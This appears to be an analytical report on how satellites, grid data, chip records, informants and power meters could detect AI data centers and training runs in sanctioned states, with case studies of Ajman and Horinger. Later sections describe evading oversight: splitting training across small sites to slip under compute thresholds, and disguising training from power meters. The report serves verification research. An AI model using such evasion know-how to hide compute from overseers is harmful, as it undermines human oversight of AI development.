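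But the weapons needed very little electricity. Enriching the uranium for one warhead probably takes about 1 GWh, assuming 25 kilograms of weapons-grade material, about 5,000 units of enrichment work and a fairly inefficient 200 kilowatt-hours per unit. The yardstick site would use that much in an hour. Enriching uranium for fifty warheads a year would take less electricity than running a 10 MW data center.

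Enrichment also relies on older technology. North Korea got centrifuge designs from Pakistan, learned to build the machines and mines its own uranium. It cannot make advanced AI chips, and neither can most rich countries. Warheads last for decades with maintenance, and a few dozen are enough to deter an invasion. AI chips fall behind within a few years, so the state would have to keep smuggling in new ones, and a model trained on a few thousand of them would be far weaker than its enemies' models.

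In 2010, North Korea began building a light-water reactor at Yongbyon, the part of its nuclear program most like a power project. Outside experts estimate its electrical output at 25 to 30 MW, less than a third of what a 100 MW data center needs. Sixteen years later, in 2026, the reactor still appeared to be starting up, a process analysts follow partly through thermal imagery. Yoo Seung-Hoon, an energy professor in Seoul, told NK Insider that a country in North Korea's position could build power plants and a modern grid in as little as five years with enough funding. However, he was describing countries that receive foreign aid and can buy equipment openly, as North Korea cannot.

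## What satellites revealed at Ajman and Horinger

Governments and their contractors publish little about their AI data centers, and some of what they publish is too optimistic. Outsiders can check some of it with satellite images, because a site that draws a hundred megawatts or more needs a lot of outdoor equipment. At Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, images contradicted a developer's account of its progress. At Horinger in Inner Mongolia, analysts used images to estimate how much power Huawei's data center could use and when each building started running.

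### What gives a large site away

Optical satellite imagery records reflected sunlight. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites photograph the same place every few days, and anyone can download the pictures for free. Each pixel is ten meters across, which is enough to show cleared land, new roads and roofs. To count cooling units, an analyst needs commercial pictures with pixels of 30 to 50 centimeters. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a recent picture of one site can cost from a few hundred to several thousand dollars, and clouds can spoil it.

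Builders clear the land, lay foundations, raise a steel frame, close the roof and walls, and then install the cooling and electrical equipment. Each stage looks different from above. Images of the foundations are especially useful because they can show how the racks will be arranged in rows before the roof covers the site.

A finished site has several recognizable parts.

| Feature | Appearance from above | What can mislead an analyst |
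|---|---|---|
| Data hall | Largest building on the site, with a flat, pale roof | A warehouse looks similar, but usually has trucks and loading bays around it |
| Substation | Gray concrete slab with metal frames, transformers and cables | In China and the Gulf it is often inside a building |
| Backup generators | Rows of narrow rectangles beside the hall, without fans | Their total capacity can be well below the site's peak load |
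| Gas turbines | Larger units with round exhaust stacks | The plant may be miles away, or the site may have none |
| Cooling towers | Blocks with a few large fans | Other cooling equipment can look much the same |
| Air-cooled chillers | Boxes with many small fans | The fans show up only in the sharpest pictures |

Epoch AI looks for cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation together, since a factory might have any one of them.

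### Ajman: a developer's claims against dated pictures

Khazna, the G42 subsidiary that is also building Stargate UAE, announced the Ajman data center on October 15, 2024. The 100 MW facility was to have 20 halls of 5 MW each, and Khazna said it had already broken ground. The Federation of American Scientists compared this announcement and a later one with satellite images taken between May 2024 and November 2025.

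The claim about breaking ground was accurate. Satellite images from May 2024, five months before the announcement, show two fenced construction yards. A Sentinel-2 image taken the day before the announcement shows the outline of the site and a dark line of disturbed earth. A sharper image from a month later shows that the line was the start of a paved road.

On April 21, 2025, Khazna said in a press release that the "steel structures" were complete. A picture from April 3 shows unfinished foundations and bare ground across much of the eastern part. Crews could hardly have finished the foundations and raised all the steel in 18 days, and pictures from May 28 and June 10 show them still working on the base of the building. The metal frame looked nearly complete only in late August, when the easternmost section still had none. The Federation allows that Khazna may have meant something else by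 "steel structures", but thinks the release was either optimistic or timed to make the project look further along than it was.

Khazna's timetable also slipped. In October 2024 it promised that the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025. The press release about the steelwork gave a new date of December 2026 for the "initial project phase". That is at least 15 months later, although the phrase is vague and the two dates may not refer to quite the same thing. The Federation considers the new date realistic. It falls 26 months after the groundbreaking, and most data centers take 18 to 30 months to build. Khazna had originally allowed less than a year. By mid-November 2025 the roof was well advanced.

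The April satellite image was enough to predict that Ajman would not open in 2025, but not to explain the delay, because an unfinished building would look the same whether the project was short of money or steelworkers. Images can sometimes show which part is missing. At Colossus 2 in August 2025, the chillers were in place before any substation or turbines, so an analyst could tell that the site was waiting for power.

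### Horinger: finished buildings and running buildings

Huawei's campus is near the city of Hohhot, on land where villages once stood. Builders began clearing all three of its zones in October 2023. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI measured the campus from high-resolution pictures.

The three zones contain nearly identical three-story buildings, but their rooftop cooling differs. In a satellite image from August 18, 2026, one building in the North zone had three cooling towers and a few small chillers, and its neighbor had no visible cooling. Two buildings in the South zone had far more cooling equipment. The equipment had not changed for at least six months, so the North buildings were probably not waiting for deliveries. They had too little cooling for AI racks, so Epoch AI left out the North zone. Measuring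 only floor area would have made Huawei's AI site look much larger.

That left four apparently complete buildings, two in the West zone and two in the South, with cooling for about 286 MW of IT power. Epoch AI then had to work out which were running.

Water vapor was one clue. An evaporative cooling tower gives off warm, damp air, which can condense into a visible plume on a cold day. Plumes appeared above Building 1 in March 2026. A missing plume is weaker evidence, because damp air often stays invisible in warm weather.

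Turning fans are a better clue because they do not depend on the weather. Many satellites record each color at a slightly different moment, so the red, green and blue images of a moving blade do not line up. The combined picture shows colored "ghosts" around a turning fan but not around a stationary one. Epoch AI also treated cars parked outside Building 4 as a sign that it was operating, though the Federation of American Scientists regards vehicles as weak evidence because they show only that staff are probably there.

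Epoch AI combined these clues into a timeline.

| Date | Evidence | Estimated IT power of the campus |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Land clearing in all three zones | 0 MW |
| June 2025 | Building 1 complete, fans turning | 42 MW |
| May 2026 | Building 4 complete, fans turning, cars outside | 87 MW |
| August 2026 | Building 5 complete, fans turning | 170 MW |
| December 2026 | Building 2, forecast | 216 MW |
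| Early 2028 | Building 6, forecast | 351 MW |

Epoch AI based its forecast for Building 2 on a September notice from the local government that the building had passed a completion filing, then added three months for Huawei to install the servers. The true date could easily be a few months earlier or later.

The four buildings have cooling for 286 MW, but the December figure is 216 MW. The main reason seems to be that Epoch AI multiplies capacity by 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the Horinger district. That share is an average for many data centers, so Huawei's AI halls could be fuller or emptier. If the three running buildings were full, they would use about 224 MW instead of 170 MW.

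Fans can also turn before a site is in use. Epoch AI's *Meta Huntsville* notes colored artifacts on a few fans at a Meta data center in Alabama. It still lists the site at 0 MW because construction equipment was on the ground and some of the land was unfinished. Crews were probably testing the cooling system. At Horinger, Epoch AI counted a building as running only if it also looked complete from outside.

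### From fans to megawatts

The amount of heat that a site's cooling equipment can remove indicates how much power its servers can use. The analyst first identifies the type of cooling unit, then counts the units and their fans and measures the fans' diameter or the unit's floor space. Epoch AI compared these features with the published specifications of hundreds of cooling products to find out how much heat a unit of a given type and size can remove. Two formulas give the power:

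IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of cooling units ÷ cooling overhead

Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The *cooling overhead* is somewhat above 1 because the cooling equipment also removes heat from power supplies and lighting, which are not part of IT power. Peak PUE is the PUE at full load, usually 1.2 or 1.4 in Epoch AI's estimates.

Epoch AI tested the first step on a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska. The building has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. From those dimensions the model estimated a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower. A permit for the site gives the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute. By the industry's usual conversion, three gallons a minute correspond to one "cooling tower ton", which is 4,396 watts:

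144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W ≈ 211.7 MW

The two results differ by less than 1%.

If the cooling overhead is 1.1, the building would have about 191 MW of IT power and, at a PUE of 1.2, about 230 MW of facility power. The IT estimate is at least compatible with Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, which lists 237 MW of IT power for the whole site.

### Where the estimate goes wrong

Omaha was one of two cases in which Epoch AI could compare its estimate with a known cooling capacity, and both estimates were almost exactly right. In other cases, it had only reference values, such as estimates based on the number of chips, and the model's results ranged from 77% to 118% of those values. Epoch AI had adjusted the model using the same reference data, so the model would probably be less accurate on unfamiliar equipment. Product specifications suggest that a unit's real capacity can range from half to twice the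 estimate, depending on factors such as fan speed, which the operator controls and a still image doesn't show.

Misidentifying the equipment can cause much larger errors. Epoch AI first took the cooling units at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for evaporative cooling towers and calculated 1.5 GW. The units were air-cooled condensers, which remove far less heat for the same fan area. Epoch AI caught the mistake because 1.5 GW was unrealistic for a building of that size. The same error might have gone unnoticed if it had turned 60 MW into 150 MW at a site in a country that publishes no permits.

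Counting fans doesn't work for some buildings. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious fans outside, but it can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects such designs to become less practical as chips draw more power.

At Colossus 1 in Memphis, which has both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers, the calculation gave a range of roughly 200 to 500 MW. That range includes the published capacity of 300 MW, but it is too wide to show whether the site has a fifth or half the capacity of a frontier cluster.

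Other evidence can narrow such a range. Epoch AI had six estimates for the Stargate site in Abilene, based on sources including substations, gas turbines and company statements. They ran from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. In Memphis, the local utility had labeled one Colossus 1 substation on a satellite image as having 150 MW of capacity. Another substation looked about the same size, so the Federation of American Scientists inferred that it could also deliver about 150 MW, and a utility statement supported this.

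In both cases, analysts could use documents that American utilities and companies had published. Russia or Iran would be unlikely to publish such documents about a strategic data center, so an estimate for a site there would probably have a range more like 200 to 500 MW than 139 to 190 MW.

### Thermal imagery

Cooling equipment shows how much heat a site could remove, and thermal imagery can help show whether the site is producing any.

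Free thermal satellite images are coarse. Landsat 8's thermal pixels are about 100 meters across, so its images can show that a large building is warm but not which of its cooling units are working. HAQAST (2025), a NASA-funded team that studies air quality, used Landsat 8 to look at a data center in Atlanta and found it visibly warmer than its surroundings.

The British company SatVu sells much sharper thermal pictures, with pixels of 3.5 meters. In December 2025 it released one of a large Bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* suggests that this is the Riot Platforms mine, which draws about 700 MW. SatVu says the heat from rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards makes clear which parts of the facility were active. SatVu has a commercial interest in that claim, but the claim is plausible because a transformer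 under load is warmer than an idle one.

The picture was probably about two years old when SatVu released it, because the company's first satellite operated only from June to December 2023, according to ESA's *About HotSat-1*. Its replacement, HotSat-2, launched in March 2026, according to Payload's *SatVu Positions Thermal Imaging as the Missing EO Layer*. SatVu's *First light, real insight* reports that on April 25 HotSat-2 recorded heat from a refinery in Santiago de Cuba, two days before the Cuban government announced that the refinery had restarted. A thermal picture could similarly reveal a data center's startup before its owner announces it.

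Nuclear analysts have used the method to study a more secretive government. Stanford HAI's *Thermal Satellite Imagery for the Detection and Monitoring of Nuclear Weapons* (2024) describes an experiment in which analysts and students compared thermal images with optical ones and other public evidence. They concluded that a previously dormant North Korean reactor was probably operating. The reactor's location was already known, and the experiment tested only whether it was running.

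Heat is much less useful for measuring how much power a site uses. Wind, air temperature and the type of cooling all change the reading. An evaporative tower carries away most of its heat in water vapor, so it can look cooler than an air-cooled chiller with the same load.

An analyst can also learn little from heat about what the computers are doing. A 700 MW Bitcoin mine and a 700 MW AI data center release about the same amount of heat, but the mine's specialized machines cannot train an AI model. The analyst would need optical images, company records or people on the ground to tell the two apart.

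### The chips under the roof

In late 2024 Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study AI computing, argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power because it is hard to tell from them the number of chips, the type of chip or the power consumption. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that optical imagery cannot show chips, but replies that it is still valuable for checking visible equipment and construction progress and for roughly estimating capacity.

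The Federation's reply is fairly strong on power, since Epoch AI's estimates of IT power are usually within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. But the Federation's support for Epoch AI's method is not fully independent, because the analyst who wrote its study had worked on Epoch AI's data center project.

Heim and Pilz are right about chips, and much remains unknown. Alibaba's data center at Zhangbei, in northern China, has almost exactly the same IT power as Horinger. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* estimates that the Zhangbei site uses Nvidia's H20, a chip that Nvidia weakened to comply with American export rules.

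| Site | IT power | Chips | Compute (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba Zhangbei | 169 MW | Nvidia H20 | 32,000 |
| Huawei Horinger | 170 MW | Huawei Ascend | 81,000 |
| Same power, with Colossus 2's chips | 170 MW | Mostly recent Nvidia | about 200,000 |

The largest of these figures is six times the smallest, and an analyst could not tell from satellite images which one applied. The comparison probably understates the H20 somewhat, because it is based on peak calculating speed, and the H20's fast memory makes it better at running finished models than at training new ones.

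To estimate the number of chips at Horinger, Epoch AI also used estimates of Huawei's chip sales over time and assumed that chips reach a data center four months after the sale. Huawei documents indicate that the campus has servers designed mainly for training and running large models. From this evidence, Cottier and Bye estimate that the three running buildings hold about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910B chips. A 910C has about 76% of the performance of an H100, which gives the total of 81,000 H100 equivalents. As a check, they calculated that Horinger would have taken about 11% of all the 910C chips sold by March 2026, a believable share for one of the largest sites in China.

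The 90% confidence interval for Horinger's compute spans a fourfold range, from 36,000 to 141,000 H100e. Even the upper end is only 13% of the compute of Colossus 2. The estimate therefore supports the conclusion that Huawei's site has far less compute than the largest American ones, but it is too rough to rank the site reliably against similar Chinese data centers.

American sites can have the same problem, but their owners often say which chips they use. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes an Epoch AI note on what appears to be one of the Memphis sites. In the satellite picture, the turbines looked connected and little construction remained, but the figure of 110,000 chips came partly from Musk's posts.

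Estimates based on sales records would be much less reliable for a sanctioned state because smugglers do not publish their sales. If a 100 MW data hall appeared in Siberia, analysts could calculate the most compute it could hold, which would be about 120,000 H100e if all 100 MW were IT power and the chips were as efficient as those at Colossus 2. They could not tell from a satellite image whether the racks held that many chips, a tenth as many or none. Turning fans or warm chillers would show only that something inside was running.

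Satellite images do not show who uses the chips in a data center. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*, an entry on a 221 MW campus in Inner Mongolia, says only that the Chinese company ByteDance "possibly" owns and uses the chips there.

### How much of the world's AI compute analysts have located

Epoch AI compares the total compute at the sites it has found with its estimate of all the AI chips that manufacturers have sold. By this measure, its database covered 46% of the world's deployed AI compute on December 3, 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The interval is wide partly because both totals are estimates.

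Epoch AI's list covered about 15% of the world's compute in November 2025, according to 404 Media, and 44% by September 2026, when it included 86 sites. Coverage has risen more slowly since then, although the world's total is also growing, so Epoch AI has to keep adding compute to its list just to hold its share steady.

The database leaves out most data centers that opened before 2024 and gives priority to the largest sites, so some of the missing half of the compute is probably in well-known buildings that nobody has measured yet.

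Most searches for data centers begin with a tip. Epoch AI learned from The New York Times that Amazon had data centers in Mississippi. It searched satellite pictures of Madison County, found a large area of newly cleared land, and recognized the buildings because they resembled Amazon's site in Indiana. While looking for a Meta data center in Ohio, it also found Amazon and Microsoft sites in the same business park.

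The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts could reliably find large data centers without knowing roughly where to look, because the buildings can appear too ordinary. The 46% figure therefore mainly reflects how well the method works on sites that companies, journalists or local officials have already mentioned. Ajman and Horinger don't show whether the method could find a site that a government had kept secret, because Khazna announced Ajman in a press release and officials held a ceremony when work began at Horinger.

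## Small and scattered sites: where detection weakens

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that analysts can reliably recognize data centers from space if they are larger than about 10 MW, enough power for roughly 10,000 H100e. Ajman and Horinger each have at least ten times that much power. Satellites may miss sites below 10 MW, and at about 1 MW, a data center's electricity use also looks like that of an ordinary business.

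### Ten megawatts and one megawatt

How small a site can be and still be detected depends mostly on its cooling. Cooling towers are economic only above 5 to 10 MW, so a 10 MW site usually has a row of them or a large chiller plant. Its building may cover just 2,000 square meters, and a cooling tower is unusual at that size: only 3% of American commercial buildings under 18,500 square meters have one. A 1 MW site is harder to pick out because it uses the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital.

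The table assumes 1 kW per H100e, as Koopmanschap and Barten do, and divides Colossus 2's 1.1 million H100e by the size of each site.

| Compute | Power | Usual cooling | What looks similar | Sites needed to match Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Few buildings of its size | about 110 |
| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets | about 1,100 |
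| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Millions of mid-size businesses | about 11,000 |

The evidence for the 10 MW figure is thin. It comes from an automated image classifier by Joshua Clymer, which recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below. The largest of those four had 3.2 MW, so the sample is too sparse to establish whether the limit is nearer 4 MW or 10. Intelligence agencies may also do better than a public classifier, but analysts usually need a tip to know where to look. 404 Media quotes Epoch AI's warning that some sites are too obscure to appear in any news or database, and that those under 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of compute.

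These limits assume that nobody is hiding anything. If a government is, Koopmanschap and Barten think sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e could escape notice, although one at the top of that range would be hard to hide.

The limit on detecting small sites matters for a sanctioned state even if it keeps its chips together. The chips that smugglers may have brought into Russia in 2024 would fit in a few 10 MW sites, and North Korea could probably power one site of that size.

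### What splitting a training run costs

The chips in a training run have to combine their results after every batch of data. Connections inside a data center typically carry 400 gigabits per second or more. A developer who spreads the chips over several sites has to either build very fast links between the sites or make them communicate less often.

Large companies can afford to link distant data centers for a single training run. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10 GW run spread across 23 American sites, each beside a gas plant with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity. Each batch takes about five seconds, so the sites can spend a quarter of a second exchanging results and finish at most 5% later than a single campus would. That requires 4,800 km of fiber carrying 6 petabits per second, about 30 times the capacity of the transatlantic cable MAREA.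 The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers. But every site in this plan is far above 10 MW, so satellites would detect them all.

The alternative is DiLoCo, a method Google researchers published in 2023. Each site trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before the sites combine their changes. This cuts the traffic between them by a factor of up to 500. However, the copies drift apart between exchanges, so the combined model learns less from the same amount of computing.

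Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that spreading a run over eight sites has the same effect as losing a third of the compute. If the same trend continues, a run over 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as a run at a single site, and a run over 110 sites would need about 2.5 times as much. The 110 sites in the table would therefore do about 40% of the useful work of Colossus 2, and matching it would take roughly 340 sites and 3.4 GW. This is a crude extrapolation, and the loss seems to be smaller for larger models.

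Google DeepMind has since made the method more tolerant of failures by no longer making groups of chips wait for each other, as described in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026). In a simulation of 2.4 million chips with frequent breakdowns, the chips did useful work 40% of the time when run as a single group and 86% when run as sixteen independent groups. This could help on a grid with regular power cuts. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the team also trained a model with 12 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns) across four American regions, using links of only 2 to 5 gigabits per second, and the model was as good as one trained at a single site.

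Training runs over the ordinary internet are still small. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a model with 72 billion parameters that was trained this way and came close to the quality of centrally trained models of similar size, though the comparison was not fully controlled. The training took about 5 × 10²³ calculations, a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, the largest known run in late 2025. *Agora* (2026) describes a public run that used 3 × 10²² calculations over 40 days. About 30 H100s running at a third of their peak speed could have done the same work in that time.

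### The power limit after splitting

Splitting a training run across sites spreads out its electricity demand but does not reduce it. When the sites are small and the links between them are slow, total demand grows because the run needs more computing to reach the same result.

That can still be worthwhile in Russia or Johor, where the grid can connect several small sites sooner than one large one. It would not help much in Iran, where the whole country is short of power at the summer peak. It would make things worse in North Korea, where, on Epoch AI's curve, doing the yardstick site's work at 10 MW sites would take about all of the country's electricity instead of a third.

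Because of the extra computing, a sanctioned government that splits a frontier-size run into 10 MW pieces would also need about three times as many chips as at a single site, and chips are usually the hardest thing for it to get. It might accept this to avoid air strikes or satellite detection. Iran's illegal crypto miners show that a scattered load of hundreds of megawatts can keep running for years while the government looks for it, but miners can use machines that anyone can buy.

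### Can splitting defeat limits on training?

Several laws and proposed treaties apply only to models trained with more than a set number of calculations. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires safety evaluations above 10²⁵ calculations. Governments can enforce such rules fairly easily if large training runs need large data centers.

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) tests that assumption with a simulator. The simulated sites are very small, each below the registration limit in the strictest treaty proposal, and are joined by ordinary internet connections. A run of 10²⁵ calculations would cost about three times as much across these sites as at a single site, and a rich enough developer could exceed every threshold in current or proposed rules. Rahman calls this an enforcement gap and expects it to grow.

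The study is more convincing about thresholds than about the frontier. Rahman concludes that split training could produce models as capable as today's best, but after the study's own adjustment for quality, its largest simulated run is equivalent to only about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations at a single site. That is roughly what OpenAI used for GPT-4, released in 2023, although newer training methods would get more from it. The simulator also extrapolates from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model to as many as 250 times that number. Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favors an international halt to advanced AI, but he is open about these uncertainties and the study's code is public.

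Transformer's March 2025 article *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* disagrees, arguing that each site would still be too big to keep secret and that others could easily track the construction of fiber links between them. This is true of Epoch AI's 23-site plan, but the objection is weaker for methods like DiLoCo, which could in theory run over a fast home internet connection.

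Rahman finds that chip registries, whistleblower programs, inspections and ordinary intelligence work could together make split training detectable again, though monitoring internet traffic would probably fail.

### Records, informants and inspectors

Most of these methods depend on somebody's help.

| Evidence | Whose cooperation it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite pictures | Nobody's | Unreliable below about 10 MW |
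| Grid data | The utility, which the state often owns | Utility records leave out sites with their own power plants |
| Equipment purchases | Suppliers and their governments | Domestic suppliers may stay silent |
| Chip sales records | Chipmakers, resellers and their governments | Smuggled chips drop out of the records |
| Informants | Individuals, often at great risk | Small sites employ few people |
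| Inspections | The state being inspected | It can refuse |

Grid data would be the most direct evidence of a large load, but it does not identify the user. A steady 10 MW load could come from a data center, a crypto mine or a paper mill. A foreign analyst would rarely see the records anyway, since a government hiding a data center would not publish them.

Equipment purchases are easier to trace when the supplier is foreign. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests collecting documents from data center suppliers, because a site needs many specialized parts besides chips. A transformer order could reveal a 100 MW site in Siberia if the transformer came from a Korean firm, but probably not if it came from a Russian one. The equipment for a 1 MW site is too ordinary for an order to stand out.

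Chip records cover more of the world than satellites do. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could identify which companies own 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips. They expect that analysts could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million with no known owner. If each of those were as powerful as an H100, together they would have nearly as much compute as Colossus 2. This is a rough upper limit on the compute anyone could be hiding, and the chips probably have many different owners.

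Chip records are best at the factory, because so few companies make advanced chips and their memory. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, considers new chips much easier to track than those already sold. If governments tracked every new chip, investigators would only have to find the older ones, which become less useful every year.

Informants can reveal a site of any size. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates human sources, including spies, whistleblowers and interviews, as usable within a year. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* expects whistleblower programs to work even if a developer splits its chips among small sites. A run across 340 sites would need many more technicians and suppliers than a single campus, and any of them could report it. People are less likely to do so in North Korea than in Malaysia.

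Inspections provide the clearest evidence, since an inspector can open the racks and count the chips. But Barnett warns that states may refuse to admit inspectors to military data centers, and a sanctioned government would probably put its best chips there. Inspectors also need to know which buildings to inspect.

### What a power meter can recognize

Inspectors who reach a site still have to find out what its chips are doing. They could install a power meter that the operator cannot alter.

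During large training runs, power use swings about once a second, which can disturb a small grid. Inference, or answering users' questions, has no such regular pattern because requests arrive at random. A program looks for the pattern in the meter's record of the site's total power.

Finding the repeating power pattern of a training run takes some care because its timing drifts when a chip overheats or a link slows down. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research. The program cuts a five-minute recording into overlapping 16-second pieces, measures which frequencies stand out in each, and searches for one that persists across pieces while changing only slowly. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, far more than an ordinary billing meter takes.

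The program caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Kimpson and colleagues also tested eight ways of disguising a run, and only one often worked. In its strongest form it hid the run in up to 73% of five-minute recordings, but a full day of metering still caught 87% of such runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. In a small experiment, a run disguised this way needed 93% more computing to reach the same result.

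These figures come from simulated power data, so they are probably optimistic for a real site. The method applies only to training in which the chips work in step. Each site in a DiLoCo run would probably still show the beat, because its own chips stay in step between exchanges, but nobody has tested this. Other machines with a regular cycle can cause false alarms. Batteries that protect the grid from power swings also smooth out the signal, so inspectors would have to put the meter between the batteries and the chips.

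Tests on real hardware have so far used single chips. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the current flowing into a chip and told training from other work with 97% accuracy. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded permitted work, then flagged anything that looked different. This caught at least 99.9% of the five-second samples that contained hidden training, with one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

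One false alarm every 8.8 hours is excellent for one chip, but a site with 10,000 chips and a sensor on each would produce more than 1,100 an hour, so inspectors would need a way to combine the signals. Kimpson's method also depends on accurate recordings of the permitted work. If the operator corrupts them, the monitor can miss training without any sign that something is wrong.

A meter is much worse at measuring how much computing took place, because it shows only total energy, and the energy needed for one calculation varies widely with how the chip performs it. Using tests on older Nvidia chips, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculate in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that in the worst case an operator could hide more computing than the machine's entire declared capacity. The hidden share falls to about 6% if inspectors can also rerun the declared work under matching conditions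 and carry out other checks. A sanctioned government is unlikely to give inspectors that much access to a military site.
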